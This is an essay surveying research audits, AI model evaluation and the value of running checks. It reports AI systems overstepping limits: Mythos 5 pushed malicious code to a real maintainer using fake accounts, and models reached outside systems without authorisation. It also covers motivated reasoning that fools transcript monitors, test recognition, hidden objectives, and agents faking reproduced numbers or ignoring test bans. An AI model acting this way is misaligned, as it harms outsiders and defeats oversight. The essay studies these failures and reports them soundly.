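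The model was much worse at comparing rows. It missed all 20 samples with duplicated rows, while the program caught all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the same files and flagged 67 of the 140 clean samples. In at least 48 of these, it made a false claim about the file, such as a wrong row count.

Neither method caught any of the 20 samples in which Dong had shuffled the values to be predicted among 30% of the rows. These were most of the 28 samples that both methods missed. Each shuffled value is plausible by itself, so a reader has little to notice. An auditor who could run a statistical analysis might see that the usual relationship between the columns had weakened, but Dong did not test this.

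### Right numbers from the wrong method

Dong's packages had a program known to be correct. In most research the code itself is in doubt, and a rerun can reproduce the published number even when the code doesn't do what the paper describes.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, measured how often this happens in AI-written research. They examined repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods and writes a report on each attempt. People checked 96 repositories by hand, using Claude models to suggest possible problems and agents to rerun the experiments. Their published totals imply this breakdown:

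| | Code matches the report | Code does not match the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reported numbers reproduced | 25 | 8 |
| Reported numbers not reproduced | 43 | 20 |

An auditor relying on a rerun alone would have approved 33 repositories, eight of them wrongly. Among all 28 repositories with a mismatch, the most common problems were leakage of test data and methods that differed substantially from their descriptions. One report attributed an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but the code used a different technique.

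Shen and colleagues also built an auditor, ReAgent, that combines the two kinds of check. It first lists a report's claims and looks for the code behind each one. It then runs the experiments that matter, and may repair file paths or settings but not the method. Its reading stage caught seven of the eight repositories that would have wrongly passed a rerun.

But that stage raised many false alarms. Judging by the published scores, it flagged 23 of the 28 repositories with a mismatch and 16 of the 68 without one. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time, while calling every repository consistent would have been right 71% of the time. An auditor adapted from Luo and colleagues' method flagged all 28 but also 66 of the other 68. Luo and colleagues designed their method for different faults, so this isn't a fair test of it.

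The 43 repositories in the lower left of the table are not necessarily wrong either. In one, the reported image-quality score was 32.24 and the rerun produced 30.66. The code matched the description, but the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last stage of the experiment and recorded the result as blocked instead of mismatched.

In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran a simplified version of an experiment to save computing time and concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement. ReAgent ran the official version and got exactly the reported figure.

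### When the records are missing

AutoSOTA released 188 repositories, but Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of them. In 79 cases a dataset or trained model was unavailable, and the other 13 lacked the report or the code. Their results therefore cover only the 96 auditable repositories, about half of the collection.

Missing records also dominate the findings of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They examined claims by four AI research systems, including their own, XCIENTIST. For each claim, they checked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code that ran was the method described, or whether the experiments supported the conclusion. In one failure, The AI Scientist v2 proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it, so the score did not measure the effect of the proposed addition.

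Across the three other systems, the researchers made 344 checks in total. They found a definite mismatch in 14 and could not settle 172, exactly half, from the records within the time allowed. For XCIENTIST, they found a mismatch in three of 362 checks and could not settle 26. They had designed XCIENTIST to keep such records and audited it themselves, so the comparison probably favors it. Counting unsettled checks as failures would raise the other systems' failure rate from the confirmed 4% to 54%.

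### People with the code and logs

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe a system that kept the code, logs and raw results behind each paper it wrote. FARS wrote 166 papers on machine learning in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Volunteer reviewers received these records and instructions to check each paper's claims against them. They wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers and reported integrity problems in 39 of those papers, or 28%.

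A language model sorted the problems by type. Among the reviews that reported a violation, 20 described methods or baselines that the paper claimed but the work did not include, 19 described numbers that contradicted each other within the paper, 16 described fabricated results and 13 described citations to papers that don't exist. The counts overlap because one review could describe several types.

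Tang and colleagues conclude that someone who read only the text would miss the most serious of these errors. That is plausible for fabricated results, which a reviewer can detect by checking the raw output and finding that the reported number isn't there. But a reader could find the contradictory numbers in the paper itself and the false citations with a library search. No group of reviewers worked from the papers alone, so the audit doesn't show how much the code and logs added.

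The 28% is also uncertain. Nobody planted faults in these papers, so there is no way to work out how many the reviewers missed, and 45 of the papers had only one reviewer. The company that built FARS ran the audit, and two of the system's authors are listed among the reviewers.

The reviewers reported violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and in 2% of those that gave the highest rating anyone awarded. Weak papers may contain more fabrication, but a reviewer who finds an invented result will also lower the paper's rating.

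### What a failed rerun means

Conference reviewers rarely have time to repeat every experiment in full. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce all 133 experimental tables and figures in 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Each agent had 30 minutes per result. This Dong is not the author of the science studies.

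The attempt failed for 85 results. In 68 of those cases, the auditing agents saw no reason to ask the authors for anything, often because the full experiment would have taken too long or the authors had already explained that they could release only a demonstration. Treating every failed run as a fault would have produced 68 unjustified complaints alongside 17 justified ones. The agents also asked for changes to three of the 48 results that did run, because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

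Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a much larger effort in July and August 2026. It invited people to use their coding agents to examine papers from ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

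Those conflicts mean that some reruns were wrong or tested different things. Many were very small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered early applicants $20 of computing credit each, which buys little computing time by machine-learning standards. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena chose a paper about measuring speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller one draft its text. JIghomena gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five mathematics problems and recorded its accuracy and the length of its answers, neither of which measures speculative decoding. JIghomena labelled the work "toy-scale" and counted no claims as verified.

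In another case, the organisers declared a paper's result incorrect and later withdrew the accusation. Dong and colleagues recount that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units. Running the code again would not have exposed the mistake, because it was in the comparison, so someone had to check what units the runtimes were in.

An agent asked to rerun a study can return the published numbers without reproducing them. Dong and colleagues cite a test on social-science papers in which agents that had the paper sometimes did this when missing materials made reproduction impossible. An auditor who receives only a matching number can't tell whether the agent reproduced it, so the STAI-X agents had to save every command and its raw output.

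### What the authors' replies changed

Before the STAI-X audit began, the authors filled in a checklist stating which script produced each table or figure, how long it should run, how closely the output should match and what they could not release. People then reviewed the agents' complaints and sent the authors 20 of them, about ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, nine of them about a single paper. The conference would not publish a paper in its proceedings until that paper's issues were closed.

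All ten teams updated their code. Four added data, five explained what their materials could reproduce or how to interpret the output, and two revised their papers. After checking the replies, the agents recommended closing 15 of the 20 issues. Human reviewers closed two more without hearing from the authors again, in one case because the calculation that an agent had reported missing was elsewhere in the code. The last three needed further explanations from the authors. One author took less than six hours to identify the files behind a demonstration. The reviewer then ran the demonstration and closed the issue.

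Dong and colleagues also tested how the checklist affected the agents' judgement. They repeated the audit of 39 results from these ten papers six times, three times with the authors' answers and three times with a blank form. The agents called for action in 68 of 117 judgements with the answers and 84 of 117 without them. Nobody established which of these requests were justified, so the answers could have reduced false alarms or led the agents to miss more faults.

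The checklist caused agents to miss at least one fault. According to one paper, a table should be assembled from saved results. All three agents with the checklist did this and looked no further. An agent with the blank form traced the table back to the original data and recalculated it. The numbers matched, but in the process the agent read the code that had generated the data and found a different threshold from the one in the paper.

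The authors' checklist answers could also expose a fault. In another paper, the authors had promised a script for calculating the results in a figure, but the script was missing. All three agents that knew of the promise asked for it. One agent without the checklist noticed the gap but let it pass as additional analysis.

All 20 issues were closed by the end, but not every result had been reproduced. In six cases the agents confirmed that the missing code had been added but could not run the full experiment. In another, a reviewer redrew a figure of running times from the authors' measurements and accepted it, although nobody had repeated all the timings.

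## Evaluating AI models from documents, internals and behaviour

A research auditor can usually look for the line of code that produced a number, but no such line explains a language model's behaviour. People write the training program, and training then sets the billions of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model responds. No single weight stands for "refuse to help with burglary", and nobody can yet read the weights and predict what the model will do in a new situation.

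### What there is to read and what there is to test

Auditors can still read a great deal about a model:

- *Developer reports* describe what the company tested, what it found and why it considers the model safe enough to use. The company decides what goes in.
- *Training records* include the data and the scoring rules that shaped the model. They can suggest where a habit came from, but not whether the model really picked it up.
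- *Transcripts*, which are artifacts like any other log, record what the model did and often the reasoning it wrote along the way, called its chain of thought.
- *Activations* are the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text. Researchers look for patterns in them that accompany, for example, deception.

A model produces activations only when it runs, so activations record a run, as a log does. But they come from inside the model and may reveal something its output doesn't.

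An evaluator probes a model by giving it a question or a task, which may take hundreds of steps. Tests can cover only a few of the situations that users will create, so evaluators also want to examine the model's documents and internals.

### METR's review of a risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts in ways its developers didn't intend, was low as of July. It considers its models unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed a severe and pervasive kind. It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent some of the harm that might remain. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

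Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

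METR can consistently accept the conclusion that risk is low while rejecting most of the evidence for it. But limited capability is only a temporary reason to think risk is low. As models improve, the case for low risk will depend more on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. But the internal version is still the company's own account, and a reviewer with nothing else can't tell what it leaves out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

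Further access also mattered for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of that section. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, while its private central estimate was just below two times and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

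### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have let outsiders test their models for years. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their unedited reasoning. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began placing evaluators inside their companies for longer periods.

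In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners working inside a bank. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

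The publication terms are better than those for the earlier review. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in models, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

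How much this helps the public depends on the redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

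Better access doesn't necessarily mean more testing. Brinsa reports that, for that assessment, METR studied internal measurements and interviewed researchers, but neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. The assessment still consisted mostly of reading, though METR had many more records than a finished report provides.

Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the October terms, which limit Anthropic's control over METR's reports but still let Anthropic control METR's access.

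### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well AI models can hack. In July 2026, it asked several models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI left the internet connected and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

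In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions by models against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Flaws in the test partly explain the model's behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone. But these flaws can't be the whole explanation, because the model also went beyond the task in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

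This live test endangered people who were not part of it and had not agreed to it, whereas a live test normally puts only the system under examination at risk. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a machine and stopped the runs within an hour, but nobody had been monitoring them live. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

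Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across only while assembling material for METR, and the fourth case was in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

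### What the model answered and what it did

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated for AISI whether better information would have stopped the attack.

When the record of a task gets too long for the model, it writes a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited it in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. In some trials they let the model continue the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated replies so that nothing reached the internet. In others they gave it the same summary and asked it directly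 about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every replay with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays, so the explicit order worked much better than the facts alone.

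Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all versions of Claude, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Asking a model questions is a kind of probe, but it tests only how the model answers them. Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to what it did many steps into a difficult task. An evaluator who had only questioned it would have learned that it could recognise the attack as harmful, and might have wrongly concluded that it would refrain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to find out.

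The model's reasoning is not a reliable guide either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

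Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads transcripts. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, though Anthropic says there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged this, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify what it did.

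Transcripts can reveal differences that a test score doesn't show. AISI put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less, and two of those, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never did. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller.

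### When a system recognises a test

A system that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. This could bias the results of AISI's experiments in either direction. The test would exaggerate the danger if a model attacked more readily than it would in real life because it thought its victims were simulated, and understate the danger if a model behaved better than usual because it suspected someone was testing its alignment.

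Both problems appeared. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked far less.

Those models may be better aligned or better at noticing tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to explain the improvement.

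Evaluators face a trade-off between protecting outsiders and making a test convincing. A capable model may notice that a simulation is fake, but a test on the real internet can hurt people. AISI partly addresses this by treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that its surroundings are simulated.

Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emission limits in the laboratory, where a car follows a standard driving cycle on rollers. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues measured cars' emissions on the road. One Volkswagen produced about 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another about 5 to 20 times.

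The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software was responsible. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the engine software and found the code that distinguished the official test from ordinary driving and changed the emission controls accordingly.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose, but a model may learn to respond differently to tests without anyone intending it. The model contains no equivalent passage of code for an investigator to find. The closest substitutes are its activations and training records.

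### What access to the inside adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the general case against relying on behavioural tests. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and look at the outputs. Such tests can easily miss rare failures, and the auditor can seldom tell from an output what caused it.

*White-box* access includes the weights and activations. It lets an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, study the computation behind an answer, and train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary tests don't bring out. Casper and colleagues also recommend what they call *outside-the-box* access, to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, partly because it helps an auditor decide where to look.

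Developers can object that such access might leak valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues propose legal agreements and security measures, including having auditors work on the company's premises. METR now has roughly this arrangement at Anthropic.

An experiment the following year gave some support to their argument. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a concealed aim. Developers often train models using a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. The researchers' model learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even where the scores were mistaken. For example, it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it would add chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

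Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. Between them, they examined the model's internals, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not discover the aim.

Four teams are a small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data included documents about the scoring errors the model had learned to exploit, and an auditor of an ordinary model may not find such explicit evidence.

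*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for white-box access. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools for examining the models' internals helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence when tested on their own did not improve the agent's investigations.

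This doesn't show that inside access is useless, since an auditor who has it can still run every behavioural test. But the access helps only if the auditor can use what it reveals. Training also affected how easy the audits were, with behaviours learned from documents easier to discover than those learned from demonstrations.

White-box access may be most useful when it is unclear whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing the internal patterns that seemed to go with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. An evaluator who could only send the model messages could not have run that comparison.

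## When running a check is worth its cost

An evaluator may spend weeks testing a model before its release, but a coding agent has to decide many times an hour whether to run code. Most agents run tests by default. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should run them only when the result is likely to be worth the time and computation.

Coding agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task in 7,745 public records of their work on SWE-bench. The average ranged from 2 to almost 19 depending on the agent and the model.

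### Repairing bugs without running the code

Lin and colleagues then had three agents attempt the same 200 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, both subsets of SWE-bench. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

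In the strictest condition, the prompt told the agent not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the researchers did not install the software that the project depends on. Two other conditions gave the agent a budget of one or three test runs. A fourth allowed any number but asked the agent to keep the cost in mind, and the last set no limit. Hidden tests decided whether each repair was correct. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

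| Agent and tasks | No runs | Budget of one | Budget of three | Mindful of cost | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents solved 279 of their 400 tasks when they could run code without limit and 274 when they couldn't run it at all, a difference of 1.25 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. They solved 21 tasks only when they could run code and 16 only when they couldn't.

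When it didn't run code, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on the Lite tasks and 62% fewer on the Verified ones, and took about half as long. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite but less than 1% fewer on Verified, and its running time hardly changed.

Despite the ban, Claude Code started test runs on 34 of its 200 tasks, though fewer than half of these runs gave it a usable result. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands altogether on the Verified tasks, Claude Code solved 63, compared with 67 with no limit. With only 100 tasks per comparison, they could rule out a five-point difference in just one of the six comparisons. The results are therefore consistent with either no benefit from execution or a benefit of several points.

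The budgets restrained the agents even less. Claude Code made about six test runs per task with a budget of one. OpenCode did best with that budget, and Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a weak model benefits from a single well-chosen run. But OpenCode made about 13 runs per task on Lite with that budget, more than with no limit, so something else in the prompt may have helped.

### Why most of the runs changed nothing

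Claude Code and Codex usually found the right file by reading. On tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time either way. They finished more than half of all tasks with a single edit, which left little for a test to improve.

When agents failed a task, their own tests often did not reveal a problem. Lin and colleagues looked at the tasks that each agent failed both with and without execution. Where the agent had tested its repair, at least one test run had passed in 81% of Claude Code's failures and all of Codex's. One passing run is weak evidence that the tests missed the problem, since a later run might have failed. Some of these repairs may also have been correct, because OpenAI's audit found faulty hidden tests in many of the Verified tasks that models kept failing.

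*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models wrote tests with how many issues they solved, using 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of all issues and wrote new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%. The models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also told four models to write more tests or fewer. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant, although the cost changed substantially for three of the models.

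These agents could still run a project's existing tests, so the experiment concerns only the value of writing new ones. The new test files also contained more statements that print a value than check one, and printing a value helps only if the agent can recognise when it is wrong.

### What a repair experiment leaves open

Both studies measured the repair of known bugs in well-known Python projects. The agent starts with a description of the problem, and the model has probably seen much of the project's code, and possibly the fix, in training. Lin and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared, but the fixes had been public for longer than the benchmark. The model also solved only about one task in ten, so any effect would be hard to detect.

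An auditor's job is different because nobody has told the auditor that a bug exists, the code may be private, and the answer may depend on how an organisation has configured its systems. Reading is then more likely to go wrong, and a test may reveal something the auditor could not have worked out from reading. Lin and colleagues mention security and performance as areas where execution may help more. Their results are a good reason not to run tests automatically on every small repair, but they give little guidance on whether to test a deployed system.

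### A rule for deciding

Suppose that a reviewer will act on a claim unless a check shows that it is wrong. The check is worth running if:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and L is the loss that the reviewer would avoid by finding out. The left side is therefore the average saving. On the right, c is the cost of the check itself, 1 − p is the chance that the claim is true, f is the chance that the check would then raise a false alarm, and A is the cost of dealing with that alarm.

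The saving is zero if any of the three numbers on the left is zero. For example, if nobody would act differently after a bad result, L is zero and the check is a waste however uncertain the claim is. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, there was plenty of reason to doubt the commercial agents' repairs, since about 30% were wrong. The low number was probably d, because the agents' tests so often passed on wrong repairs.

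*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies a simpler version as a puzzle. A prize is in one of several boxes, and each look inside a box reduces the prize's value by a fixed fraction. With two boxes and a reduction of 10%, one look always reveals where the prize is and leaves 90% of its value, so the agent should guess without looking only if it is more than 90% sure. Real checks are less reliable, so the longer rule includes d and f.

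### Two examples

The numbers in both examples are invented.

A reviewer of a small patch suggests a clearer name for a variable and adds that the change won't affect what the program does. Running the tests can check the claim about behavior, but not whether the name is clearer. Suppose that claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the tests would catch the error three times out of four, and someone would otherwise spend 30 minutes tracking it down. The average saving from running the tests is 0.02 × 0.75 × 30 minutes, or 27 seconds.

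Running tests to check a trivial claim isn't worthwhile if someone must first spend about seven minutes preparing an environment. But many projects already run their tests on every change. If using those results takes five seconds of the reviewer's attention, and 1% of sound changes cause a false alarm that takes ten minutes to sort out, the check takes an average of about 11 seconds per sound change and is worthwhile even for the same trivial claim. A trained reader that scores a patch in under a second can reduce the time further by picking out the few patches that need a run.

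For the second example, a company's manual states that its nightly backup can restore the customer database. Suppose that:

- There is a 5% chance that the backup doesn't work.
- A trial restore on a separate machine would reveal this 90% of the time.
- The company has a 10% chance of needing the backup before anyone next tests it, and would lose $500,000 if it failed. The average loss from a broken backup is then $50,000.
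- The trial costs $400 of an engineer's time. It wrongly fails for 5% of sound backups, and the engineer then has to repeat it.

The trial saves an average of $2,250 (0.05 × 0.9 × $50,000) and costs about $419, including false alarms. It is worth running unless the chance of a broken backup is below about 1%.

The engineer could instead read the backup program's log, which takes a minute. Suppose this costs $5 and catches only 20% of broken backups, since the program can report success after writing a file that nobody can open. Reading the log saves $500 on average, so it is well worth doing too. But a clean log only lowers the chance of a broken backup from 5% to about 4%, so the trial restore would still save about $1,800 on average.

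Backups do fail when people need them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished season in 2026. An AI agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted the edit, and the backup system had failed, so the producers had to cut the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. This case shows why L can be so large, though not how often backups fail.

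People rarely know these numbers exactly. The rule is most useful when the two sides differ by a factor of five or more, as they do here, because a moderate error in the guesses won't change the answer.

### What makes a check informative

A check is informative if its result is likely to differ depending on whether the claim is true. Suppose a patch has a 70% chance of being right. If 95% of right patches and 95% of wrong ones would pass a test, a pass leaves the chance at 70%. If only 20% of wrong patches would pass, a pass raises the chance to about 92%.

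Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent changes the code, then writes a test that checks whether the output is text. The test passes, but it would have passed before the change too, because the faulty program also produced text.

Xu and Wu looked for this pattern in 643 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to repair bugs in 110 tasks. Whenever the agent ran a check after starting its repair, they saved the check and later ran it on the original faulty code and on the developers' own fix. They could classify 2,548 checks that had passed on the agent's code:

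| Result on the faulty code | Result on the developers' fix | Checks | What the pass on the agent's code indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | The repair has probably fixed at least part of the bug |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | The code has changed, but in a way that the developers' fix doesn't share |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | Nothing about the bug |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | The repair may conflict with the developers' fix |

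The last two rows make up 46% of the checks. Those in the third row can still show that the agent hasn't broken something that used to work, but they aren't evidence that the bug is gone. In 23.8% of the attempts with its normal instructions, the agent submitted a repair when none of the checks it had passed could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code.

In other attempts, each time a check passed, Xu and Wu told the agent whether that check also passed on the faulty code. Of these attempts, 13.6% ended without an informative check, compared with 21.4% when the agent instead got a general reminder to think about what the check covered. Rerunning the checks took a median of 11 seconds per attempt.

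But the agent solved about 66% of the tasks with or without the messages, so better evidence didn't lead to better repairs. The evidence can still help whoever decides whether to accept a repair. Xu and Wu tried to predict which repairs would pass the benchmark's tests. Given one successful repair and one unsuccessful one, their prediction ranked the successful one higher 52% of the time without information about the agent's checks, and 69% with it.

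A test that fails on the faulty code can also mislead if the agent has misunderstood the problem, because the same misunderstanding may shape both the repair and the test. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a separate tool wrote tests for 449 tasks. Among the initial repairs that passed these tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 failed tests the researchers had held back. Both models are old, but the problem doesn't depend on a particular model. A test is more informative when its expected result comes from an independent source, such as the user who reported the bug.

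Before running a check, a reviewer can predict its result twice, once assuming the claim is true and once assuming it is false. If the predictions are the same, the check would be uninformative and the reviewer needs a different one. For example, the words "backup completed" would probably appear whether or not the backup had worked, but yesterday's newest customer record would appear in the restored database only if the backup had saved it.

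### When the check does the damage

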